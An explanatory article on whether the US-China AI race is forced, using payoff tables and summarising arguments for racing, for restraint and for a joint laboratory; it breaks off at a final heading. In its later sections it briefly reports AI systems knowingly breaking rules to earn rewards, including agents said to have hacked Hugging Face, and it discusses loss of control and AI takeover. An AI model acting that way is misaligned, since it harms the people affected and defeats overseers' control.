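# Whether the US-China AI race is inevitable, and the proposal for a joint AI laboratory

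## What the race is, and what it would mean for it to be inevitable

In the US-China AI race, the two countries are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence and to be the first to gain economic and military power from it. Many people in Washington and in the AI industry call the race inevitable because they think neither country can drop out while the other continues. "Inevitable" can mean several things, and one of its meanings comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

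### What the two countries race for, and who does the racing

Americans who talk about the race usually have a particular prize in mind: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant thinking tasks as well as people. Beyond it lies superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all such tasks. (Since September 2026 US officials have also used "superintelligence", or "SI", for AI in general. When President Trump called his country "the world leader in superintelligence" in November, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, he meant the technology as it stands, and not machines that outthink everyone.)

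AGI matters so much in this picture because of the belief that whoever gets it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, traces how this belief spread among Joe Biden's officials after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Trump's officials have been more divided. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is closer to competing for market share. China's government mostly wants AI used in factories, hospitals and offices, according to Kyle Chan, a China specialist who spoke in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). The prize matters because a country has much more reason to race for permanent dominance than for a few years of strong exports.

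Companies do most of the racing. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot in China. Private investors bear most of the cost in the United States. Chan cited estimates that spending there on data centres and other computing infrastructure would be a trillion dollars or more in 2027 alone.

Governments supply different mixes of money, chips, energy and rules. Washington buys AI for its military, speeds up permits for data centres, argues against state regulation and limits the chips that China can buy. Beijing steers through national plans, and it has been adding electricity supply faster than the United States, as R. David Edelman, a former Obama official, pointed out in the same Brookings discussion. So "the United States" in a model of the race stands for a government plus several firms that are also racing one another.

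### A short history of the race idea

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set out to build China's "first-mover advantage" in it. China was to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The council also acknowledged that China was behind, listing high-end chips, core algorithms and original theory among the things the country lacked. It wanted companies, rather than ministries, to choose the technical path.

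According to Transformer, American fears of losing a race began with that plan, and American companies soon made use of them. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officers that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company, OpenAI, therefore needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission led by former Google head Eric Schmidt warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. It called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

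On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. Applications for licences to supply Chinese-owned factories making chips beyond certain thresholds would face a "presumption of denial". In the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials gave weapons development, military planning and surveillance as their reasons. One of them also cited China's goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which Beijing had set five years earlier, partly because it saw other countries racing.

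On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched recent American ones such as OpenAI's o1. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, described the American reaction as something of a panic. Sacks said that R1 proved the revocation right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In July the White House published its AI plan under the title "Winning the Race" (Ford 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*), and the government's *AI Action Plan* page opens by claiming that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Beijing's own framework, AI+, followed within weeks and,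 according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, repeated the 2017 phrase about international competition.

By the late summer of 2026, some of the people in the race wanted to slow down. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. But he said democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, or else Chinese projects will pull ahead, a condition Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's next meeting with Xi Jinping. The two governments came away with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree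 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but no slowdown. In November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

### Three claims that "inevitable" runs together

Somebody who calls the race inevitable may mean that it is *forced*, because each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. They may instead be *forecasting* that the two countries will probably race, given their leaders, their companies and how little they trust each other. Or they may only be *describing* a race they see as already under way.

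Only the claim that the race is forced belongs to game theory. A forecast rests on evidence about politics and people, and it could come true even if racing were a mistake, because governments make mistakes. The description rests on things we can count, such as spending and export rules, and is little evidence of whether the race can stop. Someone can therefore accept the description without thinking the race is inevitable. Goldstein and Salib write that the two countries "are locked in a race for AI supremacy", and a few paragraphs later they call the race foolish and ask how to end it (*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, 2025). Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* likewise treat the race as a fact and warn that it could take humanity "off a cliff", a warning that would have little purpose if nobody could do anything about it.

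In practice, people go from assuming there is a race to arguing that their side must win it. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, for example, said, "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." That statement leaves out whether both countries might do better by stopping. Examining that question properly requires a payoff table.

### How to read a payoff table

Take two bakeries on the same street. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to open on Sundays. If both stay closed, both owners get a day off and lose no customers. If only one opens, it takes the other's trade. If both open, they split the same customers as before and nobody rests. Suppose each owner scores the results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

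| | Bakery B closes | Bakery B opens |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery A closes | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Bakery A opens | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers only rank the results, so 4 doesn't mean "twice as good as 2".

A *best reply* is the choice that gives a player the most against a given choice by the other. If B closes, A gets 3 by closing and 4 by opening, so A's best reply is to open. If B opens, A gets 1 by closing and 2 by opening, so A's best reply is again to open. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is the best reply to everything the other player might do. Opening is a dominant strategy for both bakeries.

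A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If both bakeries close, either owner could go from 3 to 4 by opening, so this is not an equilibrium. If both open, an owner who closed alone would fall from 2 to 1, so this is an equilibrium. It is stable but bad for both owners, who get 2 each when they could have had 3 each.

Now suppose the landlord fines any bakery that opens on a Sunday, taking two points off its score. (Subtracting points requires the scores to measure amounts, not just rank outcomes.) Opening alone now brings 2 rather than 4, and opening together brings 0 rather than 2. Closing is now the best choice whatever the other bakery does. So even a race that is forced in the strict sense is forced only under the current payoffs, which people can sometimes change.

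### Four games the race could be

Put "hold back" in place of "close" and "race" in place of "open", and the same table fits two countries. Game theorists give the four payoffs letters, seen from one player's side:

- R (reward) is what it gets when both hold back.
- T (temptation) is what it gets by racing while the other holds back.
- S (the sucker's payoff) is what it gets by holding back while the other races.
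- P (punishment) is what it gets when both race.

The order of these four letters decides which game the two countries are in.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Hold back | Race | Both hold back, or both race |
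| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back |

The bakeries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by opening on Sunday whether or not the other does, but both owners would rather both close than both open. They would sign an agreement to close if someone could enforce it.

Two countries are in a deadlock if each expects so much from AI that it would rather race the other than have both hold back, so neither has a reason to agree to restraint. Two bakeries would be in the same position if they drew crowds from across town by both opening on Sundays, because each owner would rather have both shops open than both shut.

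The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while any one of them can desert to catch a hare. The bakeries would be in a stag hunt if the owners valued their Sundays so highly that opening alone wasn't worth the wages, but a shop that stayed shut while its neighbour opened lost its regulars for good. Each owner would then want to close if the other closed and open if the other opened. The outcome depends on trust, so some writers call this game a trust dilemma. It is hard to be sure of the other player's restraint, but a player who is sure has no reason to cheat, so enforcement matters less than in a prisoner's dilemma.

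Harmony is the easy case. If the street is empty on Sundays, an open shop loses money whatever its neighbour does, so both stay shut without discussing it. Other orders also count as harmony, provided that R > T and S > P. A fifth well-known game is chicken, in which T > R > S > P. Mutual racing is the worst result, and each side holds out in the hope that the other will back down.

The usual argument for racing, "We can't stop, because China won't," is that racing beats holding back if the other side races (P > S). Sacks's complaint about the Biden order and Amodei's limit on pacing both have this form. The claim may well be true, but it holds in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock and a stag hunt alike, so it can't establish which of them the US and China are in. To show that the race is forced, one also has to argue that a country would gain more by racing ahead of a rival that had really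 held back than by holding back along with it (T > R). For AI, that depends mostly on how large the first-mover advantage is and on how likely a racing country is to lose control of what it builds. Formal models assign numbers to both quantities.

The difference also affects whether talk of a race can help cause one. Transformer cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that the story of a race to dominance could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. The worry is justified in a stag hunt, because believing that the other side will race is enough to make racing the best reply. It would be largely irrelevant in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would race whatever it believed about the other.

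A two-by-two table leaves out a lot. Countries choose how fast to go, not just whether to race or hold back, and they choose again every year. Each can therefore answer the other's restraint with restraint and its cheating with a return to racing, which can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs can also differ between the two sides. A country confident of winning may prefer racing to any deal, while its rival would readily accept one.

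Goldstein and Salib proposed in April 2025 that the United States and China jointly set up and run the best AI laboratory in the world. Both would get its models, so neither could use them to pull ahead of the other.

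## The case that the race is forced and must be won

Many people who would reject a joint laboratory out of hand rely on some version of this argument:

1. The first country to build superintelligence, or perhaps even AGI, will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. China will keep going whatever the United States does.
3. If China promised to stop, nobody could check whether it had.
4. A Chinese victory would be worse than the extra risk of disaster that comes from hurrying.
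5. So the United States should go as fast as it can.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at book length in *Situational Awareness*, published on 4 June 2024. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars at the time for an investment fund built on the same thesis.

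The two claims about China's behaviour are only reasons for America not to hold back alone. The conclusion that America must win also depends on the claims about how big the prize is and what China would do with it.

### How a short lead could decide everything

In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage. The country would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best humans, inventing things day and night. With them, he argues, it could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

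Aschenbrenner compares this with the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but it lost in a hundred hours of ground fighting. It lost more than 3,000 tanks, while the coalition lost 31. If a hundred years of progress fit into ten, a lead of two or three years is worth as much as the coalition's 20 or 30. If AI systems take over AI research and progress suddenly speeds up, he thinks a lead of months might be enough.

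Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, and a country that can still destroy American cities is hard to dominate even if its conventional weapons are outdated. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrents too, with better sensors to find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. This is the most speculative step in his argument, and these technologies would have to work almost perfectly, since a few surviving submarines might be enough to deter an attack. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction could slow all this down.

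Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes a weaker claim. It expects a continuing contest rather than a race that one side wins for good. In that contest, a government with a new AI capability could deploy it within weeks, which is a reason to stay ahead. But falling behind for a while is less disastrous when the contest continues, so staying ahead justifies fewer risks.

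### Why holding back looks like losing

In September 2026, while the heads of American AI companies were calling for a slowdown, David Sacks told CBS News that if the United States paused, the Chinese "will race ahead" and were clearly "not going to stop" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). On Fox News he said that China had "already rejected" slowing down. He also thought the Cold War was a poor guide, because with Chinese promises about AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

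The evidence that China won't stop is not conclusive, because some Chinese voices want talks. The Associated Press reported that Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, called for more dialogue on AI in the same week, and that a social media account linked to Chinese state media said substantive discussions could begin once the United States showed that safety rules bound its own companies too. Fox Business reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* that Sacks had said in May that the two countries had some common interests in AI, and that he pointed to their 2024 agreement to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems. None of this is an offer to stop, and Sacks may well be right about what Beijing would do, but asking the United States to act first is not a flat refusal.

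Aschenbrenner's version of the argument doesn't require China to be racing already. In 2024 he thought Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, but he expected the Communist Party to make an extraordinary effort once it "wakes up to AGI". He thought China could make good enough chips, though at higher cost, and could add electricity capacity faster than the United States, having added about as much in ten years as the whole US had. He also thought China could steal American algorithms or finished models because the laboratories guarded them badly.

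Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", though his reason differs from Sacks's. Even if inspectors could spot every violation, a treaty would fail if a cheater could reach superintelligence before the other side had time to react, and he thinks such a breakout would be too easy and too tempting. His objection depends heavily on his belief that a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, whereas a few secretly built warheads would give a country little advantage over a rival with thousands. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) also starts from how much AI could amplify a state's power.

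### What they fear from a Chinese victory

The main fear is a permanent dictatorship. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or stage a coup. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic forces that obey one leader perfectly, and AI systems that check each citizen for dissent. Anthropic makes the same point about human enforcers and cites Xinjiang, where the Chinese state already uses facial recognition and mass surveillance against ethnic minorities. Analysts at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, add that Beijing wants to revise the international order. They criticize Trump's AI plan for mentioning China only twice and not discussing China's political aims.

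Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know which values are right and isn't simply assuming that American values are better. He therefore wants a world that can still correct its mistakes, and he thinks democracies are better at that. But he writes that anyone who held superintelligence would find it terribly tempting to crush opposition, so his argument relies on American institutions restraining whoever controls the technology in Washington.

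Even someone who shares these fears has to weigh them against the danger of haste. Suppose hurrying raises the chance of an American win by ten percentage points and the chance of losing control of AI by two. Hurrying is then a good bet unless losing control is more than five times as bad as a Chinese victory. The choice is easy for Sacks, who told CBS News that the fears about AI had become "a panic" and that companies could manage the risks. Aschenbrenner has a much harder case to make because he expects extreme safety risks around the arrival of superintelligence. He argues that winning is also the way to handle those risks carefully.

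### The lead as a safety margin

A country with rivals close behind risks being overtaken if it stops to check its work. With a large lead it can stop, and Aschenbrenner talks of "cashing in" part of the lead, for instance by delaying for six months at a critical moment or by giving much of the available compute to safety research. He thinks the difference between a two-month lead and a two-year lead could easily determine whether things go well.

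Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. It argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also distrusts Chinese laboratories' safety practices. It says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a test by the US government's testing centre, in which one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, though the test result is the government's.

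Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had sketched a strategy of this kind in 2024. His "entente" of democracies would build AI quickly while denying rivals the chips. Authoritarian countries could then share in the economic benefits if they moved towards democracy, or face a military that AI had made far stronger. Transformer notes that he credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a policy research institute.

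This strategy leads to export controls on chips, because governments can block shipments of hardware much more easily than the spread of ideas. In December 2025 Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Chhabra (2025) also faulted the Biden administration for acting too slowly. Anthropic cites an analysis that estimates the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic expects the advantage to compound, because more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and models, and those models help to build their successors.

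Many people took DeepSeek's R1 as proof that export controls had failed, because a Chinese company had built a strong model cheaply. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he wrote his essay on the controls because newcomers to the field had misread this. He said costs had been falling all along, and people were paying attention only because the company was Chinese. By mid-2026, The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted tighter controls and a coalition of democracies that shared supply chains and shut adversaries out. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the matter was urgent because AI moves so much faster than politics. In four years, models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

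Chinese models are still close behind. Anthropic attributes this to talent and to gaps in the controls. The Decoder's article *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* lists chip smuggling and the use of American chips in foreign data centres. Chinese companies also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If Anthropic is right, closing these gaps would widen the lead. But the gaps also show that a lead in chips doesn't automatically produce an equal lead in models.

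Sacks also wants to win, but he has drawn the opposite conclusion about chips. He would rather see Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own. The dispute over chip sales is largely about what winning means. His position makes sense if the goal is market share, but selling China its most important input looks foolish if the goal is to reach superintelligence first.

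### Whether the leader would spend the lead

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it by slowing down. In June 2026 Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The six-month delay that Aschenbrenner has in mind would leave the United States with a lead of three months at most, and possibly none, even if China continued at the same pace and stole nothing.

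The leader may also not want to stop. Several American companies share the lead over China, so if Anthropic stops for six months, OpenAI or Google will probably pass it long before any Chinese laboratory does. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with Amodei about export controls, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he objects that Amodei's January 2026 essay in effect commits to racing on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. The same reasoning may still justify racing with a two-year lead.

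In September Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down on their own, while granting that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. He added that a refusal would expose their safety talk as a bid for favourable regulation. His advice is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts, unless he didn't expect them to follow it.

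Defenders can answer that a lead is worth having even if it goes unused, because a country only two months ahead can't choose to pause. Export controls are meant to address the worry that a rival would catch up during a pause, since a rival short of chips can do less in that time. A leader can also bargain. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China go best when America is far ahead, and Aschenbrenner points to the United States' offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for promises not to build nuclear weapons.

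The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks because the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain was aimed at countries without the bomb. The Soviet Union, which corresponds to China here, already had a large arsenal when it signed the treaty in 1968, and it kept that arsenal. The other replies do show that a country acting alone needs a lead to be careful, but they give little reason to expect that a country with a lead will be careful.

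### The argument as a game of sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models the contest as a series of games between the United States and China. In the first game, each country chooses once whether to cooperate or sabotage the other's progress. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so they sabotage each other.

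A country that sabotages its rival even though cooperation brings the most growth must care about its position as well as its wealth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this in a formula where a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's, and ψ measures how much the country minds the rival's strength.

Some invented numbers show how the formula can produce Root's result. Left alone, each country reaches a capability of 10. Sabotage costs the saboteur 1 and the victim 4. With ψ at one half, each country's score is its own capability minus half of its rival's:

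| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| US cooperates | 5, 5 | 1.5, 6 |
| US sabotages | 6, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

If China cooperates, the United States can raise its score from 5 to 6 by sabotaging. If China sabotages, the United States can raise its score from 1.5 to 2.5 by doing the same. China faces the same choices, so both sabotage and score 2.5, half of what each would have scored if both had cooperated. The incentive to sabotage comes entirely from the rivalry. If ψ were zero, each country would care only about its own capability, so sabotage would only lower the saboteur's score by a point, and neither country would do it.

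Root then makes the game more realistic, which at first makes matters worse. He adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that come with an AGI breakthrough and raise the stakes of falling behind. He also lets the players meet repeatedly, which sharpens the competition in his model, although repetition often helps cooperation. A plausible reason is that a country that has fallen far enough behind can no longer punish cheating. Finally, he allows pre-emptive strikes. A country that fears a rival's breakthrough may attack first, and the rival, expecting this, has a reason to move earlier still.

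Others at RAND and elsewhere disagree about how to reduce that danger. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In a paper from Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations more stable.

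Root's last extension, by contrast, adds risks that build up over time and threaten everybody, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. These could create conditions for cooperation. The table can show this if both scores drop by two points whenever either country sabotages, to represent the shared danger of a hostile race. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then scores 4, which is less than the 5 from cooperating, but sabotaging a hostile one still scores more than tolerating it (0.5 against −0.5). This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country would cooperate if it trusted the other to.

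The race is forced in Root's first game partly because the game doesn't yet include the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* concludes that competing countries will cut safety work to the minimum, partly for the same reason. Its security formula has no term for a disaster, so safety can appear only as a cost.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts a race even when the disaster is counted in the payoffs. Countries go ahead whenever leading beats following, even if the leader also expects a loss. The paper calls this situation the "suicide region". For example, if the leader can expect −10 and the follower −30, each country would rather lead. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs.

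But both numbers apply only if somebody builds AGI. If nobody does and both countries get zero, neither has a reason to go first and take −10. On this simple reading, the suicide region is also a stag hunt, and a pause wouldn't need to change the payoffs if each side could be confident that the other was keeping it. The argument that the race is forced then depends mostly on Sacks's claim that nobody can check.

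### The same fear in Beijing

Chinese officials and commentators have their own reasons to fear coming second. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. In September Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and warned that others could use them to threaten the country's critical infrastructure. He also saw a threat to China's political and ideological security.

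They also see a plan to hold China back. The Associated Press reported that the Chinese government has accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai interpret his June essay in light of Anthropic's commercial and political interests, and see a gap between technology companies' safety claims and what those companies stand to gain.

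These statements are about vulnerability and containment, and stop short of Aschenbrenner's view that the loser of the race would be at the winner's mercy for good. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024), the American writer Grace Werner argued that if China's leaders came to share that view, they would see American chip restrictions as an existential threat and fear another "century of humiliation", the Chinese name for the period from the 1840s to the 1940s when foreign powers dominated the country. They would then try to catch up by any means available, including theft. If they thought they couldn't, they might try to stop American progress by disrupting the production of advanced chips, or even by attacking Taiwan.

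## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

If China might start a war to stop an American breakthrough, as Werner fears, then people who expect the breakthrough have a reason not to race for it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) generalizes this argument. It responds to people who want a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, which a congressional commission on China had urged Congress to fund a month before the paper appeared. Without disputing what those people believe about superintelligence, the paper argues that anyone who holds those beliefs should fear the race.

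### What the argument takes for granted

One of the two premises Katzke and Futerman borrow from the case for racing is that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. This requires the country's military power to grow very quickly, because a rival could match a gradual rise or intervene before it was complete. The country's AI must also be able to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.

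The other premise is that governments are rational, know what superintelligence could do, and care about their own survival above all. Scholars call this outlook defensive realism. Advocates of racing need this premise too, because a government that didn't know what superintelligence could do wouldn't race to build it, and because they say America must race to protect itself rather than to conquer others.

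The argument is much weaker against people who reject the first premise. Anthropic, which expects a long contest with no final winner, could accept most of the argument and still want a lead. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

### Why the runner-up might attack

Suppose China's leaders learn that an American laboratory is a few months from superintelligence and believe, as Aschenbrenner does, that they won't be able to defend themselves once the system works. Until then, they can still attack the data centres that train it or the factories that make its chips. Katzke and Futerman think they might try a limited attack, with cyberweapons or conventional weapons, and hope that the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons.

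Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the leader to avoid this danger, each with a problem:

- Its rival might not understand what superintelligence means. But then the rival isn't racing, and the leader has no need to hurry.
- It might keep the project secret. That is hard when the project needs huge data centres and a great deal of electricity, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
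- Its rival might hold off because it still expects to win. That happens only in a close race, where nobody has months to spare for safety.

Better security against spies doesn't solve the problem either, because if China can't keep up by stealing the American model, it has more reason to attack.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and governments might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if one side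 could see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. They also expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many advanced chips come from there.

A war could also start by mistake. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win a fight. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a country that merely suspects its rival can find its submarines may make its nuclear forces ready to launch at shorter notice. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's argument has a serious problem, but a frightened country could still panic if it didn't agree with Fearon.

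The motive for an attack grows with the size of the prize. If superintelligence brings no decisive advantage, China has little reason to start a war over it, but America also has little reason to hurry. Advocates of racing therefore can't dismiss the danger of war by saying that AI won't be so powerful. They could say that Beijing doesn't yet believe in the prize, which fits the Chinese statements so far. But Beijing may change its mind, and an American crash programme would be a good way to persuade it. (Some strategists would build a system of deterrence on threats of sabotage, which is a separate proposal.)

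### What the winner would face

A country that won without a war would own a machine able to beat any army, including its own. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of it. They argue that if AI can give one country a decisive advantage, losing control would do more damage, because an AI that can overwhelm great powers can also overwhelm its owner. Losing control would also be more likely, because only very fast progress could put one country too far ahead for others to catch up. At that speed, researchers would have little time to check whether a method that controls one generation of AI still works on the next.

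Rendall and colleagues point out that some AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn a reward. They cite reports on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Defenders of racing can answer that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, because researchers need powerful systems to study and, later, to help with the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Racing also makes testing less useful, because a laboratory that discovers its next model is unsafe may be unable to stop without falling behind.

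Better control methods would also leave other dangers in place. Besides preventive war, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that society could face a series of disruptions it can't absorb, and that power could gradually pass to AI systems even if each one does as it is told. They also worry about whoever ends up in charge of the AI.

This last danger matters most to people who want to win the race for the sake of democracy. Whoever gains a decisive advantage over foreign armies could also use it against their fellow citizens. The advantage might belong to one company, one project leader or part of the security services, and Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far more likely to succeed. Racing adds to the danger because the builders work fast and in secret. Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution to contain this power, while Katzke and Futerman doubt that any checks and balances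 could.

Rendall and colleagues have further doubts about Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and make AI safe afterwards. He seems to assume that America can reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and can then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that Washington will care about safety once it has won.

The danger at home makes winning less valuable, but still better than losing. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance if America stayed democratic. Someone could reasonably prefer a risk of dictatorship at home to the near-certainty of one imposed from abroad.

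### Why a close race is a bad one to run

In March 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Goldstein and Salib argued that China's catching up is a reason for the two countries to agree to stop racing. Most people in Washington conclude instead that America should race faster. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, should run, but if both are at the starting line, they should agree to cancel the race.

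For example, suppose winning is worth 10, losing −30 and cancelling the race 0. A country with a 95% chance of winning can expect 9.5 − 1.5 = 8, so racing makes sense. At even odds, it can expect 5 − 15 = −10, so cancelling is much better. The outcome of a close race is also less certain, which gives a cautious country another reason to avoid one.

Goldstein and Salib weren't sure that China had caught up. OpenAI had already announced a stronger model than the one R1 matched, and it claimed, without publishing evidence, that DeepSeek had distilled one of OpenAI's models. But Goldstein and Salib's argument gets stronger the closer China is to the US.

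Goldstein and Salib also consider an objection to their analogy. AI has no finish line, and each extra bit of lead may be worth more than the one before. An AI that is 5% better than the rival's might bring an extra 5% of world output, while one that is 10% better might bring 20%. The country in front would then have good reason to speed up. They answer that two evenly matched countries gain the least from extra effort, and that each can cancel out the other's effort by matching it.

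That answer works only if the rival can match it. A government that expects its rival to run short of chips may accept poor results now in the hope of much better ones later.

A country with a big lead in the footrace also has little reason to stop. If American export controls widen the lead, as Anthropic hopes, they will make a truce less attractive to Washington, even if Beijing wants one more than ever. Goldstein and Salib accept that if nobody can cancel the race, two runners at the starting line should "run like mad". Their argument shows how valuable a truce would be, but the two countries still need a way to reach one, and Goldstein and Salib suggested the joint laboratory.

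### How the payoff table changes

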